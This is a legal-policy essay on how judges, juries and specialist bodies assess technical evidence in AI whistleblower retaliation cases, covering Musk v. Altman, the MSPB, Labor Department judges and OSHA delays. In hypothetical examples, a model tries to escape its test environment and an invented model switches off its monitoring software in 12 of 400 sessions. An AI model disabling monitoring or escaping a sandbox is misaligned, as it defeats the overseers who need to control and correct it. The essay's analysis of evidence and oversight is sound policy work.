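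Experiments come closer to measuring whether non-specialists can judge technical evidence. Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist who ran many of them, reviews the work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, Florida judges read about a psychologist's planned testimony in a workplace harassment case. Some read about a sound study, and others read a version with no control group (people who did not get the treatment, for comparison), a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the outcome. The judges admitted the testimony at the same rates whichever version they read, and they very rarely mentioned the flaw when explaining their decisions.

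Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera tried again in 2019 with 111 judges and 95 attorneys, who read about an expert's intelligence test of a person in a lawsuit. The test was either highly reliable or not, and in one version the psychologist had an expectation about the result. These differences didn't change the judges' decisions or their ratings of the science. But if the researchers divided the judges evenly, only about 37 read each version. A study of that size has about a 50 percent chance of missing a real difference between admitting 60 and 80 percent of the testimony. The judges could write questions for the expert but got no answers, whereas a judge in court can keep asking.

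All of these flaws have equivalents in AI testing. If an engineer reports that a model tried to get out of its test environment, someone should check how often a control, such as an older, harmless model, produced the same log entries. If she changed the model and its instructions at the same time, the instructions may explain the difference. If she expected trouble, she may have read ambiguous entries as signs of it. A judge who overlooks these problems in a study of intelligence could easily overlook them here, and they affect whether the engineer's belief was reasonable as well as whether it was true.

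### What jurors do with flawed evidence

Jurors have similar difficulties, although the findings are less consistent. In some experiments mock jurors noticed a missing control group, and in others they did not. They were worse at noticing confounds, or that the experimenters knew what result to expect. They were also less critical of a study presented in a simulated trial than of one they read about elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed that a judge had already checked it. A flaw can therefore go unnoticed if the judge was relying on the jury to catch it.

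The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from bad science. In the second half of Chorn and Kovera's study, 192 mock jurors watched or read a simulated trial in which a lawyer questioned the expert about the test's weaknesses. The questioning did not improve their evaluation of the test, even in a version where the expert conceded that her expectations could have biased the result. In an earlier experiment, cross-examination did help jurors see that a study lacked a control group, so it seems to work for simple flaws.

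Opposing experts often made jurors doubt both sides, whether or not the original study was sound. In a retaliation case, that doubt hurts the employee, because she has to prove that her concern was reasonable and loses if jurors believe neither expert. Kovera reports one exception, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and explain why they undermined its conclusion. An expert who replays the model's test on a screen, and then replays it with the innocent explanation removed, may therefore help the employee more than another hour of cross-examination would.

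Some jurors can recognise better evidence, however, though they may not know how to use it in reaching a verdict. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research above two kinds based on clinical intuition. They also rated one kind of intuition above the other, and their verdicts did not consistently follow their ratings.

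Defenders of juries prefer to compare them with judges in real trials. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 American criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judges agreed with the jury about 78 percent of the time, and the figure for civil trials was about the same. Disagreement was no more common in difficult cases, which suggests that jurors could follow difficult evidence. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod later studied 160 trials in 33 states and also found no sign that agreement fell as cases became more complex.

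This is good evidence that juries are not much worse than judges at what trials usually require, but it does little to show that either can assess an AI evaluation. Few of those trials depended on a contested scientific method, and a judge and jury can agree because both overlooked the same flaw, such as a missing control group. The evidence does weaken one argument for sending AI cases to judges alone, since a judge's better education does not seem to help much.

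### What Rule 702 requires

A judge must decide whether to let an expert testify before jurors hear the evidence. Judges usually ask about testing, error rates and acceptance in the field. These questions come from *Daubert*, which also includes one about peer review. *Black Robes and White Coats*, an article on medical expert witnesses, explains that they are not a mandatory checklist. Koehler (2019) calls the guidance sensible but vague, and thinks judges should look to the wider scientific community for the answers.

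Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The expert's knowledge must also help the jury, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the methods to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The drafters thought that too many judges had admitted poorly supported expert opinions and left the jury to assess them.

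In the earlier invented example, an evaluator's model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 400 test sessions. Her expert might want to make any of the statements in this table.

| Statement | How someone could check it | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 400 sessions | Read the logs and repeat the test | The logs, or the program that sorts them, may be wrong |
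| A faulty test did not cause this | Change the instructions or tools one at a time and run it again | Something else may have changed too |
| The model would do the same in a customer's water plant | Make the test more like the plant | The model may behave differently in real use |
| Models like this will probably cause a catastrophe within ten years | Wait ten years | Nobody has a record of similar forecasts to compare it with |

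A report that a model misbehaved in 12 of 400 sessions can mislead a judge, because 3 percent looks like an error rate. The error rate in *Daubert* is how often the method used to reach a finding gives wrong answers. Suppose a program sorts the logs and wrongly flags 2 percent of normal sessions. It would raise about eight false alarms in 400 sessions, so perhaps only four of the 12 were real. An expert who had checked the program against sessions that people read line by line could tell the judge this, but without that check, the accuracy of the 3 percent figure would be unknown.

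The third statement is partly a measurement and partly a forecast, and most disputes about a release will probably involve a similar statement. The expert can measure what the model does in a realistic copy of the plant's systems, but has to argue that the copy is realistic enough. A judge could reasonably admit the measurement and restrict what the expert says about the plant itself. No measurement supports the fourth statement, and a federal judge in California recently had to decide how to handle testimony of that kind.

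### Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed the organisation's charitable purpose. He chose Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly 50 years, as his expert on AI safety. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company's motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", although Altman had signed a warning about extinction from AI.

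Russell wanted to offer four opinions. The first was that AI is a powerful and transformative technology. The second was that AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm unless there is more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it. The third was that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) despite the risks. The fourth was that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

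In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and admitted all of his opinions except the one on catastrophe. OpenAI had objected that his opinion on incentives rested on little more than his own word. The judge found that his experience in the field and the evidence he cited of massive private investment supported it. She also did not require him to address OpenAI's own safety practices, because his general opinions were relevant to Musk's claim about the charity.

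The judge rejected Russell's opinion on catastrophe because of the probabilities it relied on. His report cited estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and OpenAI objected that he had not analysed them himself. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. Musk's side later confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities in his report as his own. The judge held that an expert cannot simply pass on what other people have said outside court. She also found that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

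Her concern about prejudice is easy to understand. A risk of 1 to 3 percent a year adds up to roughly 10 to 26 percent over a decade, so the same estimate can sound small or frightening depending on whether a lawyer cites the yearly or the ten-year figure.

The same order shows that a court may admit a rough estimate if the expert explains it. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. The judge admitted the estimate because Wazzan listed the factors and explained how each one led to the range, and she left the jury to weigh the complaint about cherry-picking. The percentage seems unlikely to be much more certain than a forecast about AI, but Wazzan had worked it out himself, and OpenAI's lawyers could question him about every step.

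Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, tried again on 30 April, just before Russell testified. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Molo called it ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe. She acknowledged that AI has risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial about them, but that this was not that trial.

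SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour, then testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. The judge's limits did not keep extinction out of the courtroom, because Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone". The jurors therefore heard the most frightening claim from a party to the case and not from the professor, who could have explained the reasoning behind it.

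OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, so their verdict does not show what they thought of Russell's testimony. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed Musk's claims.

A judge might weigh testimony about the danger differently in a retaliation case under the AWPA. The employee would have to address the danger, so the testimony would be more useful to the jury and harder to dismiss as a distraction. The objection to borrowed numbers would still apply. A judge would probably exclude an expert's quotation of Paul Christiano's 10 percent, or anyone else's figure, so the expert would do better to explain how the particular model could cause harm. The opinions the court admitted from Russell were very general, so they would also help an employee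 less than they helped Musk.

Devin Kim's suit against xAI may produce another ruling on such testimony. Kim has since become president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to Claims Journal. He should have no trouble finding people to testify about catastrophic risk, but they will need to work out any numbers themselves.

### Whether specialists do better

Supporters of screening still have to show that specialists would make fewer mistakes. They can probably show this for research methods. Kovera mentions earlier work in which advanced psychology students were far better than advanced law students at evaluating statistics and study designs. Staff at an AI safety institute would presumably be more likely than a juror to ask how a harmless model behaved in the same test.

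But specialists don't necessarily know how often their own methods fail. *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science* (Murrie, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 183 working forensic analysts. Most could not name a source that documented their discipline's error rates. Their own estimates varied widely, and some were unrealistically low. The CSAFE survey found that judges underestimated error rates less than some forensic practitioners did. AI evaluators may be more careful, but their field is much younger than fingerprint analysis, so they have had less time to learn where their methods fail.

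A specialist body's reputation can also make its mistakes harder to notice. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes work by de Roo and colleagues, who found that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports and were less critical of reports from well-known institutions. If the same happens with a government AI institute, its errors would be harder to correct in court than those of an expert known to be paid by the company.

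Specialists look weakest at forecasting. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked some of the AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Other participants, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a 50 percent date of 2116, although this should come no later because occupations are made up of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

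In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, to forecast AI progress over the next few years, and it later checked some of the forecasts against events. The specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. That result alone proves little, since events with an 8.6 percent chance do happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on three standard AI benchmarks. The specialists were closer each time, which gives some support for asking specialists.

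An official who judged a warning about AI's abilities in 2025 against the typical 2022 forecast would probably have called a correct warning far-fetched. That is a reason not to reject an employee's concern merely because most specialists expect slower progress. It doesn't make every frightening forecast reasonable, because the 2022 forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and a model can be very capable without harming anyone.

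Safety evaluators face an easier task than forecasters when they read logs, and an institute could measure how well they do it. It could have two evaluators judge the same sessions separately and count how often they agree. Some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each evaluator called 10 percent of sessions dangerous at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly on sessions both called harmless. So 85 percent agreement would show hardly any skill, and a judge or juror would need somebody to point that out.

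## Independence, speed and the willingness to speak up

An adjudicator who can read a model's logs perfectly may still be of little use to the engineer who collected them if the president can fire the adjudicator for an unwelcome answer, the company controls which evidence the adjudicator sees, or the ruling comes years after the model's release. The engineer may also keep quiet if she can't predict the ruling, and then nobody will judge her concern.

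### The president and the MSPB

Congress tried to shield the MSPB, which decides retaliation appeals by federal employees, from political pressure. Its three members serve seven-year terms, no more than two may belong to the same party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for cause. President Trump nevertheless acted to remove Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, in February 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) records that he also acted against the Special Counsel, whose office receives federal employees' disclosures. For part of 2025, the MSPB had too few members to decide appeals.

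Harris went to court and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The next day the justices declined to hear Harris's case (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

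By then the board had narrowed its own role. The Justice Department had dismissed two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, citing only the president's power under Article II of the Constitution. One of the board's administrative judges ruled for them, but in March 2026 the board's two members, both Republicans, reversed the ruling. They held that the board cannot hear appeals from officials whom the Constitution lets the president dismiss at will. Government Executive's *MSPB relinquishes jurisdiction over some federal worker appeals* (2026) quotes their assurance that an agency cannot escape review "merely by invoking Article II authority".

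How the board reached this decision is as worrying as the result. *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes how the Justice Department, the employer in the case, told the board that it was bound by a legal opinion from the department's own lawyers. Political Wire (2026) quotes a *New York Times* account of a "concerted pressure campaign" by the administration on the board before it ruled.

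Baker and colleagues think the board misread the Supreme Court, which has long allowed Congress to protect lower officials as long as the president can remove whoever supervises them. They warn that the board's reasoning could expose many other career staff, including scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency and reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. A government scientist who tests AI models might be in a similar position. The decision concerned the ordinary protections against dismissal, not the whistleblower statute, so its effect on retaliation claims is unclear. In an unusual step, the full Federal Circuit took up the case (Federal News Network, *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing*, 2026) and scheduled argument for December 2026.

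Liz Oyer, formerly the Justice Department's pardon attorney, got no answer from the board. The department fired her in March 2025, shortly after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. An administrative judge dismissed her appeal to the board without prejudice, so it could resume later, while two other appeals went ahead, according to the Federal Circuit's *Oyer v. MSPB* (2026). In June 2026 the board put her case off for at least another six months. In September she sued in federal court, saying that more than 16 months had brought no substantive review and that the board had proved "a dead end". Government Executive's *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement* (2026) gives the history of her claim, which rests on the Constitution and civil service law, not on a protected disclosure.

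Most federal employees can't go straight to court. In another dispute involving immigration judges, an appeals court had asked whether the board and the Special Counsel could still give employees a fair hearing after the removals of 2025. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in May 2026 because neither side had raised that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight* reports that the justices read the civil service law as sending workforce claims through the board. But Maurene Comey, a dismissed prosecutor, persuaded a trial judge that a removal under Article II falls outside the board's jurisdiction (Bednar 2026, *Maurene Comey’s Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin*).

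Federal employees do have one independent safeguard in the Federal Circuit, whose judges hold office for life. The court revived the claim of the fellow who criticised the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI tool, but more than five years after he lost his job.

### In-house judges at the Department of Labor

An engineer with an AWPA claim would start at the Department of Labor, where the ALJs face two constitutional objections from employers.

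One is that a company has a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves that right in "Suits at common law", roughly the kinds of claim that ordinary courts traditionally heard with a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the penalties were meant to punish, as a court's award might, and that the fraud claim closely resembled one that courts had heard since before the country's founding. The Court did not overturn an older decision that lets an agency impose penalties under detailed workplace safety rules, because the common law had nothing like those rules.

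It is hard to say which of those two cases a retaliation claim resembles. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Business Assault on DOL Judges Begins With Whistleblower Claims* argues that employees' claims for money damages need a jury. An employee can reply that the common law generally let employers dismiss people for any reason, so Congress created a new kind of claim when it banned retaliation.

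In September 2025, a federal judge in Virginia rejected the jury argument when Comcast used it against two former executives who had brought a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. This was one of the first rulings on the Labor Department's judges since *Jarkesy*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Denies Comcast Bid to Move Whistleblower Case From DOL* (2025). Courts had also ruled against challengers in other fields in 34 of 38 decisions by November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling* (2025).

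The Supreme Court may soon change this. It has agreed to hear *Sun Valley Orchard v. Department of Labor*. The department had acted against a farm for not giving foreign workers the housing and kitchen access it had promised, and an appeals court compared that action to a suit for breach of contract. If the farm wins, employers will surely argue that a claim for lost pay after a dismissal is much the same. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit went further and held that some claims belong in court even when the agency only wants to order a company to stop doing something. A company in Texas could use that ruling to argue that an administrative law judge may not order it to give an engineer her job back.

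The other objection is that ALJs are too independent. Their department can remove them only if the MSPB finds good cause. The Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that several layers of such protection are unconstitutional, according to ABA Journal's *Job protections for administrative law judges are unconstitutional, DOJ concludes*. The Fifth Circuit held the same about National Labor Relations Board judges that August, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Decision on NLRB ALJs Raises Constitutional Questions* (2025) reports. One of the challengers was SpaceX, now the parent company of xAI.

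In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas applied similar reasoning to a whistleblower's case. The judge barred the Labor Department from hearing a former employee's complaint against the pipeline company Kinder Morgan while the company challenges the ALJs' protection from removal (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case*, 2025).

The two objections would affect an AI engineer differently. If companies win the right to a jury, her case moves to a court that is slower and more expensive but that the president does not control. If they win on removal, she may keep her hearing before an ALJ, but the government can fire that judge more easily.

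Even a challenge that fails can delay a case. In the Comcast dispute, the administrative law judge ordered the company to hand over financial records and make two senior executives available for questioning. Comcast then sued the department. In a Reuters column republished by XM, someone on the whistleblowers' side said the company was using the lawsuit "to withhold discovery".

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by letting companies, as well as employees, take AWPA cases to federal court. The Congressional Research Service discusses this approach for agency penalties. Giving companies that choice would answer the jury objection, but a company with a large legal budget would probably go to court every time, and the engineer would lose the cheaper hearing.

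### Who controls an AI safety institute

AI safety institutes have less formal independence than the MSPB or the ALJs. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce. When the department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. That role makes sense for a testing body, but it would be awkward if CAISI also had to tell a company's employee that the company is wrong.

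The institutes also need the companies' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. An institute that upheld an engineer's warning might therefore find it harder to get access to the company's next model, and its staff would know this when they read her logs. Even honest staff might give the company the benefit of the doubt in close cases, where an engineer most needs help.

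A law could give an institute the right to inspect models without the company's consent, which would greatly reduce its dependence on industry. Independence from the president is harder to arrange after *Slaughter*. The traditional American solution was a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, by five votes to four, because the majority thought the Fed does not exercise executive power. An AI regulator that could order a company to delay a release would almost certainly exercise executive power. If it could only publish findings, it would have a better argument for protection but less ability to prevent harm.

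A neutral expert working for a judge, if the judge can find one, has less need of the company's goodwill.

### How long each route takes

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) first investigates every complaint to the Department of Labor. A legal analysis on JD Supra reports that OSHA took on 3,352 whistleblower complaints in 2025 with about 114 full-time staff in the programme, or roughly 29 new complaints per person. The average from 2018 to 2023 was 3,027 complaints a year.

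OSHA's investigations are slow. In early 2020 they took an average of 279 days, up from 238 in an audit five years earlier, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. Many of those complaints came under a statute that allows 90 days. In the region that includes California, where many AI companies are based, an older audit found that 88 percent of investigations had overrun their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days, according to Whistleblower Network News. If AWPA cases moved at the 2020 pace, the typical engineer could go to federal court more than three months before OSHA finished its initial investigation.

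Going to court is no faster. A federal civil case that goes to trial usually takes about three years to get there, and appeals add more time. Administrative judges at the Merit Systems Protection Board often finish within months, but a case can then wait for the board itself to rule. Between January 2017 and March 2022 the board had too few members to vote, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

No published count covers AI cases, and the available outcome figures come from different years and kinds of claim. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* gives the results of an official audit of OSHA cases under three statutes, and ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013) gives OSHA's totals for fiscal 2012. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) analysed more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab's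 work on employment discrimination is the nearest comparison for the courts.

| Forum and claims | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, three statutes (Safety+Health) | Year to October 2009 | 2% found to have merit; 77% dismissed or withdrawn |
| OSHA, all its statutes (ISHN) | Fiscal 2012 | 405 settled, 1,665 dismissed, 565 withdrawn |
| OSHA, Sarbanes-Oxley (Moberly) | First three years of the act | Employees won 3.6% |
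| ALJs, Sarbanes-Oxley (Moberly) | First three years of the act | Employees won 6.5% |
| Federal courts, employment discrimination (Clermont and Schwab) | 1979 to 2006 | Employees won 15% |

Moberly concluded from reading the decisions that the department's adjudicators interpreted the new statute strictly and sometimes misapplied it. The percentages alone could not have established this. The figures in the table also don't show that courts are fairer to employees than OSHA, or that OSHA catches more bad claims.

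Success rates can make accurate investigators look biased against employees and an error-prone jury look balanced, because strong and weak cases end up in different places. Filing with OSHA is free and requires no lawyer, so many weak claims start there, while companies often settle the strong ones. Suppose OSHA receives 1,000 complaints, of which 250 are strong, and companies settle 200 of those. If investigators decide the other 800 without a mistake, employees will win 50, or about 6 percent. Suppose also that 100 lawsuits reach a jury, and half are strong because lawyers who are paid only if they win have turned most weak clients away. A jury that gets one case in five wrong will side with 40 of the employees with strong cases and 10 of those with weak ones, a success rate of 50 percent.

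The figures also combine every reason for losing. An employee can lose because she filed late, or because her manager never knew about her report, without anyone considering whether her belief was reasonable. To compare adjudicators on that question, a researcher would have to give the same files to ALJs, jurors and specialists and see how often they agreed with one another and with what investigators later learned.

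### Deciding whether to report

These delays and doubts affect people who never file a claim. Beri and Baker studied what had discouraged 30 whistleblowers before they came forward. Fear of retaliation was a factor in 13 of the 18 cases where the evidence allowed an answer, and social pressure in 14 of 21. In 12 of 17, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. An employee with that doubt may care less about winning a lawsuit than about whether the recipient of her report can understand it and act on it.

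Their fears were realistic, since between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 suffered retaliation and about half had their careers damaged. Yet at least 87 percent had some moral motive, which suggests that many people accept serious risks to report something they think is wrong. But the sample includes only people who reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many others stayed silent. Beri and Baker expect the personal consequences to be especially serious in AI, because the pay is so good and the industry is so small that everyone seems to know everyone else.

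An unpredictable standard makes this worse because people with strong evidence may underestimate their chance of protection. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in pay and shares if her company dismissed her and the law didn't protect her, and she puts the chance of dismissal at 60 percent. With strong evidence, her real chance of protection might be 90 percent, which gives an expected loss of $60,000. She might accept that to prevent an accident. But if she has no idea how an adjudicator would judge her logs, she may guess that her chance of protection is 50 percent and calculate an expected loss of $300,000.

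A colleague with weak evidence, whose real chance is 10 percent, may make the same guess. His true expected loss is $540,000, but he would also estimate it at $300,000. So the uncertainty discourages the engineer with good evidence and encourages the colleague with weak evidence, when a legal test should do the opposite.

If an official body could rule within a few weeks that the engineer's belief was reasonable, and the law made that ruling binding in any later case, she would know her belief met the legal test before she risked her job. Her colleague would learn that he needed better evidence. Beri and Baker suggest only non-binding advice, which would leave some risk but could still help, particularly because people in this position are often too distressed to think clearly. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such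 as panic attacks and insomnia.

The danger is that official specialists will wrongly tell an engineer her fear is unreasonable. She will probably then drop it, even if she was right. If she reports it anyway, the company will use the specialists' answer against her.

How much this matters depends on how many people with reasonable concerns would have spoken up without a ruling. Suppose 40 out of 100 such engineers would have done so, but once the body exists, all those it approves report and the rest stay quiet. If it approves 80, the number of warnings doubles. If it is overworked or cautious and approves just 30, the number falls from 40 to 30. The real effect would be less extreme, since some engineers would report without approval and others would stay quiet despite having it.

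### What employers have to fear

Employers have good reasons to want a demanding test. Every report about a model's behaviour takes up the time of people who can read the logs, who are often the people responsible for making the model safer. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they seldom lead to penalties, because a company then still gains by obeying the rules. That is a good argument about incentives, but an investigation burdens a company even when it ends in the company's favour.

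Secrets are a more serious worry for AI than for most industries. An engineer's evidence might include an unreleased model's weaknesses, or a way to escape a test environment that attackers could copy. Federal trade secret law protects people who give such information in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a company could accuse an engineer who made one of taking its secrets. Both the engineer and the company would be better off if such reports went to a body with secure rooms and staff with clearances, which most state attorneys general do not have for AI models.

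Companies also fear that employees will use reports to make themselves hard to dismiss. Someone who expects a bad review can send a warning to the attorney general a week before it, and the dismissal that follows will look like retaliation. SB 53 then puts the burden of proof on the company, so a demanding test of reasonable belief is one of the few ways the company can end a bad claim early.

Motive is a poor way to spot such claims. Beri and Baker studied only reports that succeeded, and at least a third of the whistleblowers appeared to have a grudge. A company does better to rely on its records. If managers documented an engineer's poor work for months before she sent her report, they can show that to a judge. They will struggle to persuade anyone that their criticism was unrelated to the report if it first appears in her file the week after.
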